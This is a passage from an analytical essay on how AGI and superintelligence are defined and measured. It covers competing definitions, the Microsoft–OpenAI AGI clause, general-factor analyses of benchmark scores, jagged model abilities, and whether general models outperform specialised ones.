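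The total also depends on the weights. If storing memories counted for 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to about 44. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. A system with full marks on every ability scores 100 under any weights. But the weights can change which of two systems below 100 is closer to AGI, so two companies could agree on what AGI is and both believe they were in the lead.

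The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100 requires mastery of everything tested, which Hendrycks and colleagues say describes a highly proficient individual more than someone who merely has a degree. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, praises this one for its long tradition of testing and its clear comparison group. But it finds that the definition leaves open whether a system may wait for a prompt or must act on its own, an ambiguity that matters for decisions.

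Researchers also disagree about whether a system may use tools when it is tested. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when developers compensate for missing memory by feeding a model enormous amounts of text each time, or for unreliable recall by letting it search the web. They think these workarounds create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people use and its parts are increasingly hard to separate. They admit this is a little like saying that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. The choice can greatly affect scores, as it did when Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3 with and without a memory of its earlier reasoning. Firms that sell finished products have good reason to prefer testing the whole system, but the stricter test is more useful to researchers who want to know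 what the model lacks.

### Whether AGI already exists

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a Nature comment that AGI has already arrived. They use a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they think that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but that people can recognise clear cases without one, as when they credit humans with general intelligence but not pocket calculators. Chen and colleagues want to judge machines' intelligence as people judge one another's, from conversation and behaviour alone.

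Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next is expert work, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues find that leading language models reach the first two, and they don't insist on the third because few people reach it. They also don't require perfection, a body or the ability to set one's own goals. They compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

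Philosophers raised several objections in the comments on Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin pointed out that an enormous table of stored answers could pass any typed test, although nobody would call it intelligent. He argued that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in other people because we know they work much as we do, and that this reasoning doesn't apply to computers. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, yet dismiss a demand for motor skills as human-centred bias.

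Maudlin's objection matters greatly for whether machines think, but less for a company's goal, because customers can value good work whatever produces it. Story's objection is a bigger problem, because a company needs to know which abilities are on the list. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related complaint that Chen and colleagues slip from discussing general intelligence to using the term AGI.

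Another commenter, David Duffy, compared the gaps in language models to neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages memory, and thought that people with such conditions can still be generally intelligent. That seems right, and it shows why Chen and colleagues can conclude that AGI has been reached while Hendrycks and colleagues disagree. Chen and colleagues ask whether a machine has the kind of intelligence that people have, which someone with amnesia still has. Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether it can match a well-educated adult at everything on their list, which severe amnesia would prevent. If Chen and colleagues are right about what AGI means, it is a coherent idea but no longer much of a goal, because the leading models had already reached it by early 2026.

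Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reached a similar verdict on Astra using the consultancy's own definition of AGI. Forrester had published that definition 13 months earlier, so it could not have adjusted it to suit the model. But the first of the definition's four stages requires only that a system be effective in a specific domain under close supervision. OpenAI's charter requires high autonomy across most work, so a system could meet Forrester's definition and still fall far short of OpenAI's.

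### The standard for superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues avoid some of these arguments by setting a very high standard for superintelligence, their ten-year contest against tens of thousands of experts. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010 because better tools make people more capable. Without this limit, the experts could match an ASI at any task by building one and having it do the task.

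They also considered defining ASI as a system that does as well alone as with a large group of people helping. They rejected this definition partly because it might be much harder to meet, since people may keep improving themselves with AI for a long time. It could also give the false impression that people had become obsolete, when someone would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

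Nobody can run the contest with the experts, so a tester would have to choose problems that whole fields had worked on for a decade without success and check whether the system could solve them within about a year. A handful of solutions wouldn't be enough, because an ASI has to excel at virtually everything. But if a system kept solving such problems in medicine, engineering, law and economics, it would be hard to deny that it was an ASI. A company could therefore probably recognise an ASI, even if it could never measure how far away one was.

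The 2010 baseline is less helpful for comparing companies. By the time one firm's system passes the test, its rivals' staff will be working with powerful AI too, and the system may be only slightly better than those staff. Meeting this definition would be extraordinary by the standards of 2010, but it wouldn't show that the company had an advantage over its rivals.

### Learning in place of doing

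Most of these definitions depend on what a system can do when it is tested. Sutskever's remark that a human being is not an AGI is an objection to that approach. He agreed with Patel that, on this view, a superintelligence would be a mind that can learn every job, and would join an organisation much as a new employee does. A company with this goal would have to say how long a system may learn on the job before being judged.

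Goldfeder and colleagues also want to define the goal by what a system can learn instead of what it can do. They assess rival definitions by three criteria. The goal must be feasible, at least in theory. It must be internally consistent, so anything called general has to be general. It must also be assessable, with a clear measure of progress that can guide what to work on next.

They find that every definition they consider fails these criteria. They call the one from Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because they think human abilities aren't general. They call the definition in *Levels of AGI* infeasible because no system with finite resources could perform so many tasks so well without learning them first. They list the wording of OpenAI's charter twice, once as inconsistent because valuable work is only a subset of all tasks, and once as impossible to assess because the set of tasks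 keeps growing.

They also think human performance is the wrong standard. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player ever, but it isn't especially hard to write a program that plays far better. He is good at chess only compared with other people, so a field that aimed to match him would aim too low.

Their alternative is superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They measure SAI by how quickly it learns.

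SAI does reasonably well on feasibility because a learner can acquire each skill when somebody needs it, rather than having to hold every skill at once. It must still be able to reach a superhuman standard at any human task, an ability no existing system has shown. If being possible in theory is enough to make SAI feasible, then AI that matches the breadth of an educated adult is feasible too, since educated adults show that such breadth is possible.

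The definition's consistency is harder to establish. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid the word "general", but "any task humans can do" is as broad as what other people mean by it. They also write that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds laundry, although by their definition an SAI could learn to do either. These statements are compatible if an SAI produces separate specialists as needed. Goldfeder and colleagues expect adaptation to require many kinds of model working together, so it isn't clear that a company pursuing SAI would end up with one system.

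Goldfeder and colleagues regard assessment as SAI's main advantage, and it is an advantage for a single task, because a tester can give two systems the same unfamiliar job and time them. But suppose one system learns to read X-rays in a day and to keep accounts in a month, while another has the opposite times. To decide which is closer to SAI, someone has to say how much each task matters. Goldfeder and colleagues leave utility undefined, so their measure can't rank these two systems. They also criticized OpenAI's charter for covering an open-ended set of tasks, but SAI does the same.

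Speed also needs a unit. A company with ten times as many computers might train a system in a tenth of the time without having found a better way to learn. Measuring examples or energy used instead of time would correct for that, and could produce a different ranking. SAI gives researchers a useful direction, especially if they fear that the field is rewarding memorised skills, but like the definitions it is supposed to replace, it doesn't specify when the goal has been reached.

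### Whether a better definition would help

Some critics think the search for a better definition is itself a mistake. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume they share a goal. Another is "generality debt", in which developers who promise a tool for everything can put off deciding what it is for and how to test it, much as programmers take shortcuts that they have to fix later. A third is treating choices about values as if they were technical. Defining AGI by economic value, for instance, means choosing which human activities count.

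They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals, and that the people AI affects have more say in choosing them. They also consider the objection that a better definition would solve these problems. They concede that *Levels of AGI* arguably avoids the illusion of consensus by separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks. They also say they can't rule out further improvements.

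They still reject the reply. They argue that people often want AGI as a goal because they want a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think the words "intelligence" and "general" encourage hype no matter how carefully anyone defines them. If the field must have one overarching goal, they would choose supporting and benefiting human beings.

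This argument applies more strongly to a field than to a company. A field loses something when everyone pursues the same idea, but one firm can pursue AGI while others work on weather forecasting or prosthetic limbs. The worry about hype is about the effects of the term "AGI", and even a well-defined goal can have bad effects. Generality debt does apply to a single firm, because a company that can't say what its system is for will struggle to say when the system is finished. It is no easier to say when the goal of benefiting human beings has been met, although researchers have established ways to check whether a particular tool helps its users.

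Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have a different reason to doubt that anyone could recognise AGI on arrival. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), they contrast it with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because the explosion was unmistakable and its consequences came quickly. People care about AGI because of its expected effects on the world, but they have to define it by properties of the system. The effects also depend on other things, such as how industries reorganise around the technology, which takes years. Whether a system will transform the economy is therefore still undecided when it is released, and they conclude that people can only identify AGI meaningfully in retrospect.

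The conclusion follows if AGI means AI that transforms the world, but not if AGI is defined only by abilities, since a tester could give a new model all the tests from Hendrycks and colleagues in its first week. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that people couldn't learn what they wanted to know from the score. That is a fair warning to a company that expects to predict its place in history from its test results, but the company could still aim for a particular score and know when it had reached it.

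Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in May 2025 that a declaration of AGI would not be "an actionable event" for businesses, though there was at least one exception at the time.

### When Microsoft and OpenAI needed a definition

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Under a clause in their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison follows the clause's wording through years of announcements. He observes that OpenAI's charter had a public definition of AGI, but that an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI exists needs a more concrete one.

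In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had settled on a more concrete definition in 2023. According to documents OpenAI gave to investors, AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion.

The figure came from the investors' agreements, not from a theory of intelligence. It makes some sense as a commercial term, since OpenAI would be free of its obligations to investors at about the time it could afford to pay them in full. As a test of intelligence, it could give the wrong result, because a narrow system that designed profitable drugs might pass, while a system that could do any human job might fail if rivals had equally good systems and competition drove prices down. The test also concerned the ability to earn the money, so someone would still have had to judge whether OpenAI had that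 ability before it had earned anything.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that he didn't expect anyone to achieve AGI as the contract defined it any time soon, and called self-declared AGI "benchmark hacking", according to Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing About 'AGI'?*

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure for declaring AGI. OpenAI could still declare it, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until then or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer depended on AGI. They would last through 2032 and cover models developed after AGI as well. The announcement didn't include the criteria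 the panel would use.

The clause lasted another six months. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said that the definition and the procedure were unchanged. On 27 April they revised their agreement again, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts as at least the third revision since the start of 2025. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost exclusivity. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* says that OpenAI will continue sharing revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the clause had ended.

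The episode shows that the charter's definition was too vague to decide who owed what to whom. The companies first replaced it with a sum of money and then added a panel, and neither is a technical test. Contracts can rely on expert judgement, as when a valuer sets the price of a house, but valuers mostly agree about what they are valuing. Under the October terms, the choice of panel could have decided which definition of AGI applied. A panel of Chen and his co-authors would probably have verified AGI in early 2026, while one of Hendrycks and his co-authors would have refused, and more evidence about the models wouldn't have made them agree.

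The end of the clause is much weaker evidence about the concept. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, so they would have had reason to fight over the declaration even if AGI were unmistakable. They also had other things to bargain over. Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft had hinted it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon's cloud business, as Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported. The new terms let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider and gave both companies dates to plan around. Businesses often replace an uncertain condition with a fixed date, and doing so doesn't show that the condition was meaningless.

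### A threshold for one kind of work

A company that needs a trigger can choose one narrower than AGI. Todd recommends replacing talk of AGI with more precise stages, such as AI that can automate programming or AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI" as AI that can develop markedly better AI from start to finish without human input, and note that it could arrive before or after AGI. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI began to talk more about AI capable of autonomous research after Altman said in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term".

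Anthropic's safety policy includes a trigger of this kind, a threshold for how much AI accelerates AI progress. It applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it wasn't relying on observations of current ones.

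A threshold for one kind of work avoids many of the difficulties of defining AGI, such as choosing a representative sample of adults or deciding how many points in mathematics make up for a lack of memory. Measuring the acceleration still takes judgement, because it means comparing how fast research is going with how fast it would have gone without AI. To define the full automation of research precisely, Todd suggests asking whether progress would slow down more if a company stopped using AI or if it dismissed all its human researchers, though no company is likely to try either. METR, an outside evaluator, published its own estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic five days before the company's announcement, so Anthropic is at least not the only source of evidence.

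Relying on expectations is more debatable. Outsiders can't check a forecast when a company makes it, and two honest companies with equally good models could expect different things from their next ones. Using forecasts is defensible in a safety policy, because a rule that waited for observed acceleration might take effect too late. The same wording would have caused serious problems in the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, because it would have let one company end the other's rights by announcing what it expected to build.

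## Whether abilities improve together in one model

A company can treat AGI as a single research problem only if work on one ability also improves the others. Much of the evidence on this comes from a statistical method that psychologists invented to study people.

### How to find a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers now check whether AI models show the same pattern across benchmarks (standard tests for AI).

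Researchers start with a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescale every column to have a variance of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores doesn't count for more than the rest. They calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 1 if the scores fall on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Then they find the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. If it accounts for most of the variance in the table, one number per model can roughly reproduce all the scores, and they call it a general factor.

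Suppose there are n tests and every pair has the same correlation, r. The first component then gives every test the same weight. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, so each weight is 1/√n. The variance of the weighted sum is (1/n) × (n + n(n − 1)r), which simplifies to 1 + (n − 1)r. The n tests have a total variance of n, so the first component's share is:

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If every pair of ten tests correlates at 0.7, the first principal component accounts for 73 per cent of the variance (7.3/10), and the other nine account for 3 per cent each. If the tests were uncorrelated, each component would account for 10 per cent.

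The first component's share of the variance also depends on the number of tests. With two tests correlated at 0.7, it is 85 per cent, so a high figure from a few tests is less impressive than it looks. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that people's scores on different mental tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.5. With ten tests, the first component would then explain 50 to 55 per cent of the variance.

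Some studies instead use factor analysis, a related method that analyses only the variance that the tests share, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with those for principal components.

### One dominant dimension

The method needs many test-takers, and until recently there were too few capable language models. An early attempt, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor in 591 models. They had downloaded data on 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-copies to avoid counting almost the same model many times. Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, tended to score higher on this general factor, but the gains shrank as models grew.

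Four studies from 2026 also find one large dimension, but they differ in how many smaller ones they find. They are *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer), *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos), and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu).

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance in the largest dimension |
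|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | 78% to 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

Zhu's tests have an average correlation of 0.79. For that value, the formula above gives 81 per cent, close to the 79 per cent in the table. This suggests that the equal-correlation case is a reasonable approximation of real benchmarks.

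Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but more than three-quarters of the table was empty. The percentages above come from small blocks without gaps. One block has only six models, so it can't show more than five dimensions, however varied the models' abilities are. A better test was to hide some of the known scores and predict them from the rest. The predictions were most accurate with two dimensions, one for general capability and one that separates, for example, coding from competition mathematics. Scores on five benchmarks predicted a model's other scores with a median error of about four points.

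Zhu examined whether tests of paid work, such as professional assignments and the use of software tools, measure something that academic tests miss, and found that they didn't form a separate factor. A simple average of the other tests accounted for 77 per cent of the variance in a work test that Zhu had held back. Using three factors raised this to 81 per cent, but the improvement disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. Models that are good at exams are therefore usually good at simulated office work too, although Zhu notes that this doesn't show how well they do real professional work.

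Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, even though few of the models had taken the same tests. Their equation is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. If a benchmark's difficulty were halfway between those two values and α were 4, GPT-4 would score about 11 per cent and GPT-5 about 89 per cent.

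Ho and colleagues assume that one number can describe a model, though they acknowledge that this isn't strictly true. Their equation, which relies on this assumption, accounted for an average of 81 per cent of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It did worse where companies have different priorities. Anthropic's Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

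Genewein and colleagues recommend this method for extrapolating AI progress. But *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the size of a unit on such a scale depends on modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ, so a rise from 1 to 2 needn't be the same increase in ability as a rise from 2 to 3.

### What a general factor leaves open

A general factor can appear even if abilities have nothing to do with one another. A company might have one team that improves its models at law and another that improves them at mathematics, with no shared methods or data. If each team adds ten points a year, the models' scores in the two subjects will be perfectly correlated over several years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns about this effect in its own data. One of its benchmarks includes models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that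 far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Researchers can partly correct for this by subtracting from each score the part predicted by the model's release date. When Krakauer did this, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Zhu's first factor fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent of the tests' shared variance, although the result was uncertain enough to be consistent with no fall. Zhu also reports that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) corrected for model size in a similar way, which lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

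A substantial general factor therefore remains after these corrections. A model that scores well for its release date on one test usually does so on others. But the corrected figures are hard to interpret, because a general ability would also improve over time, and the correction removes that improvement. The remaining factor could also reflect money, since a rich company can afford to work on law and mathematics separately and do both well.

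The choice of tests also affects what a general factor shows. Developers know the prominent benchmarks and train models to do well on them, a practice with no close parallel in research on people. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that a factor analysis needs tests that cover most of the relevant abilities, which took psychologists decades to assemble for people. It also suggests that AI may need a different set. If nearly all the tests are written problems with checkable answers, a general factor shows only that models improve together on that kind of problem.

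The method also can't detect a weakness that every model shares. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories, and because the two scores were the same, that test couldn't have affected a factor. More generally, correlations describe differences between models, not how evenly one model's abilities compare with a person's. The scores below are invented.

| | Mathematics | Picture puzzles |
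|---|---|---|
| First model | 60 | 10 |
| Second model | 75 | 20 |
| Third model | 90 | 30 |
| Typical adult | 50 | 85 |

The models' two scores are perfectly correlated, so the first component accounts for all the variance. Yet every model is better than the adult at mathematics and far worse at picture puzzles. If progress continued in equal steps, the next model would reach the maximum score in mathematics, while models would need six more steps to match the adult's score in picture puzzles. Progress towards AGI could therefore be one process and still take much longer than the best scores suggest.

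Some psychologists would use the word "general" for the correlations between abilities across models. Ilić and Gignac discuss a proposal that AGI should mean this pattern rather than a human level of ability. On that definition, AGI existed among fairly weak models, and a company couldn't build it into a single product because the pattern is a property of a group of models. The definition is a reasonable use of the psychologists' term, but none of the companies are trying to build AGI in that sense.

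Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only improve that ability. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. The first component in Epoch AI's analysis accounted for about half the variance. The second, which was only borderline significant, described models that are good at operating software but weak at vision and mathematics, a pattern that a colleague of the post's author recognised as Claude's. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents without also obtaining exceptional mathematical ability, which Epoch AI took as slight evidence for the contingent world.

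A company could build a broad model whether the link between abilities is deep or contingent. If the link is deep, a single advance would improve many abilities and repay its cost many times over. If it is contingent, the company would have to pay for each improvement on each task, and general progress would continue only as long as its money and training data lasted.

### Jagged abilities

Researchers call AI's abilities jagged because models are superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. For example, in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar game-like environments, in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3 per cent in the standard setup. ARC Prize verified the scores, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. People can solve all the environments. The model could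 evidently solve them too, but whether it did depended heavily on the software around it, a dependence with no obvious human equivalent.

The same model also led a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). It controlled a simulated humanoid on ten kinds of task and succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The result is evidence of breadth as well as unevenness, because the model could attempt tasks that a specialised system like Deep Blue couldn't, but was far from reliable at them.

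Haznitrama and colleagues tried to find the source of such unevenness by adapting tests psychologists use to study mental functions. In one, a player opens boxes to look for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain any. A language model retains nothing from one move to the next, so the researchers gave each model a full record of its earlier moves. Several models still scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, when the researchers added a written description of what the picture already showed. The eleven human participants did about equally well with pictures and text.

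On another test, which involves finding the missing piece of a pattern, people found pictures much easier than strings of symbols, but the models had more trouble with the pictures. Most of the models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the result shows how a model can have an ability, such as working out a rule, and be unable to apply it to information in a different form.

Scores on the picture puzzles also had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. The puzzles seem to measure an ability outside the general factor, but the researchers tested at most ten models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The models' average across all the adapted tests correlated at 0.86 with the standard benchmarks, so most of what these tests measure seems to rise with general capability.

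### Fixing one weakness at a time

Jaggedness would be easy to explain if developers had to teach models each skill separately. The main evidence for this in *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) is how companies now produce material for reinforcement learning. They use "environments", each of which gives a model tasks and scores its attempts. Mechanize, which makes environments, describes each one as the work of a single engineer who spends a week fixing one failure observed in a leading model. Reed also quotes Zhengdong Wang, who said that larger models used to bring "bundles of capabilities", whereas "now we put in the work to unlock each one".

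Reed concludes that models become good at what they get to practise, and that their uneven abilities mostly reflect what is in the training data. Programming is unusual because the internet holds a vast amount of actual code, while for most other work it holds descriptions and advice. For example, Reed says a model can learn to write persuasive strategy articles about the board game Dominion without learning to win it. Closing an investment round or negotiating with an armed group leaves even less of a record to learn from.

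The strongest part of this argument is about missing data, because even a model that learns well can't learn without data. The evidence from environments is weaker, partly because Mechanize sells them and so has a commercial reason to emphasise how many a developer needs. The fact that people build environments one at a time also doesn't show that a model learns only the task in each one. Medical students study particular patients and later treat others. Similarly, an environment that teaches a model to check its work in a spreadsheet might also teach it to check a legal contract.

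Reed accepts that reinforcement learning may generalise better than Mechanize's description implies, but would have expected AI companies to demonstrate this by now. Epoch AI is more cautious. It considers the heavy spending on specialised environments better evidence for the contingent world than Claude's profile is, but notes that companies might spend the money even if skills transferred well. It suggests testing models on an unusual task they were never trained on and checking whether their scores rise with general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

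Krakauer thinks the general factor is getting weaker, as we would expect if developers now add skills separately and the skills don't transfer. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64 per cent among those from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length appeared. But the later group contained only four models.

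Krakauer also removed the general factor and found that most of the remaining correlations between five benchmarks were negative, averaging −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation beneath the general factor, but most of the result follows from the method. Removing the general factor is almost the same as subtracting each model's average, so the remainders must add up to roughly zero across the five benchmarks. That alone forces an average correlation of about −1/4. The pattern among the pairs is more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing short programs, as one would expect if skills spread more easily to related tasks than to distant ones.

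More recent data don't show a collapse in the relationships between tests. Zhu's figure of 79 per cent comes from a leaderboard in July 2026, well after training on environments had become common, but it combines models with different release dates, so it isn't directly comparable with Krakauer's. For each of 27 models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos also used data from before its release and five of its own scores to predict its other scores. Their median error was 4.8 points, so the old relationships had mostly survived. This could be because skills generalise, or because several companies fixed the same weaknesses at about the same time.

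### Taking one ability out

Another way to test whether abilities are separate is to train a model without material on one of them. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

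The removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the new model still gained 48 points over its predecessor, compared with the 57.5 it would have gained without the removal. If hacking skill came only from studying attacks, the score should have fallen much further. The most likely explanation is that breaking into software mostly takes the same skills as writing and repairing it, which Moonshot did not want to remove. The filter may also have missed some of the material, which would make hacking look less separable from other skills than it is.

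A complete test would also compare the two versions on every other skill. If programming had got worse along with hacking, the two would be hard to separate, whether a developer wanted to improve one or weaken it. Otherwise, a developer could at least weaken one skill without harming others. Hacking and programming are also closely related, so the result is little evidence about whether a model that programs better will be better at picture puzzles or at running a business. It does suggest that a company can't choose a model's abilities one by one. Even a company that wanted superhuman skill in a single field, as Suleyman proposes for medicine, might also get a good deal of unwanted skill in neighbouring fields.

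## Whether one general model outperforms specialised ones

Even if one model can be good at everything, a company could still have no reason to build it. If specialised models did each job better or more cheaply, firms that focused on one field would take customers from firms that tried to cover every field.

Developers build specialised systems in several ways, and some compare better with general models than others. They can train a model from scratch for one task, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold. They can train a general model further on one field (fine-tuning). Or they can leave the general model unchanged and write software that directs it through one kind of work (orchestration).

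### The argument from limited resources

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialised models should outperform general ones because a system with limited resources does best by concentrating them. In biology, an organism that becomes better suited to one niche often becomes worse suited to others, so natural selection tends to favour a close fit to local conditions. They think markets select models in a similar way, because buyers drop those that are too costly or unreliable at the work that matters to them.

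They also point to negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a model worse at another. Training changes a network's parameters in whatever direction reduces its errors. If two tasks need opposite changes to the same parameter, the result is a compromise between them.

Suppose a model has only one adjustable number, and the best value is 1 for task A and 0.8 for task B. A developer who trains a separate model for each task estimates these values from limited data, with an average squared error of, say, 0.04. Training one model on both tasks amounts to averaging the two estimates. This halves the random error to 0.02, but the average is centred on 0.9, which is 0.1 from the best value for either task and so adds 0.1², or 0.01. The total is 0.03, so the shared model is better at both tasks. If the best value for task B were −1 instead, the average would be centred on 0 and the shared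 model's error would be 1.02 on each task, a severe case of negative transfer.

With ten times as much data, the error of the separate models falls to 0.004. For the two similar tasks, the shared model's error falls only to 0.012, because more data can't remove the compromise between them. A specialist can therefore outperform a general model even on closely related tasks if its own field has plenty of data, and a general model helps most in fields with little data.

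Real networks have billions of parameters and can keep different settings for different tasks, so they rarely have to compromise this much. Many are also designed to avoid such compromises. In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of the network are divided into many parallel blocks, called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters but uses 35 billion at a time, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Seven In-House AI Models At Build 2026* (2026).

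Goldfeder and colleagues take routing as evidence that general models do best by specialising internally. But routing also saves money. MAI-Thinking-1, for example, runs only about 3.5 per cent of its parameters for each piece of text. Developers train the experts together, and the method doesn't require one expert to handle law and another medicine. Even if Goldfeder and colleagues are right about why routing works, a company can use it to sell the benefits of specialisation inside one general model.

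### Domain knowledge and domain focus

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, which set a new standard for predicting protein structures through training and design choices specific to that task. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could match it without recreating a specialised model within itself.

This seems to conflict with "the bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 observation that methods that improve with more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson, but they distinguish domain knowledge, such as facts about proteins that engineers build into a program, from domain focus, such as spending all of the program's training on proteins. They expect domain knowledge to become less useful as computing power grows, but domain focus to remain useful.

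The original AlphaFold had both a narrow focus and built-in knowledge, so we can't tell from it which one mattered. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that handles related proteins more simply and drops a component built around the geometry of amino acids. The new version was still accurate, and it could also predict how proteins bind to DNA and drug molecules. That fits the distinction between focus and built-in knowledge, although the program's focus widened as its built-in knowledge shrank.

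In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared hand-built specialisation with general training on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The company gave o1, its first general reasoning model, more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. Engineers then added a procedure for choosing which answers to submit. The resulting system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem and ran them on test inputs it had generated itself. It grouped programs that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

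o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have earned about 156. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, which scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It wrote only 1,024 programs per problem, and the researchers simply submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation.

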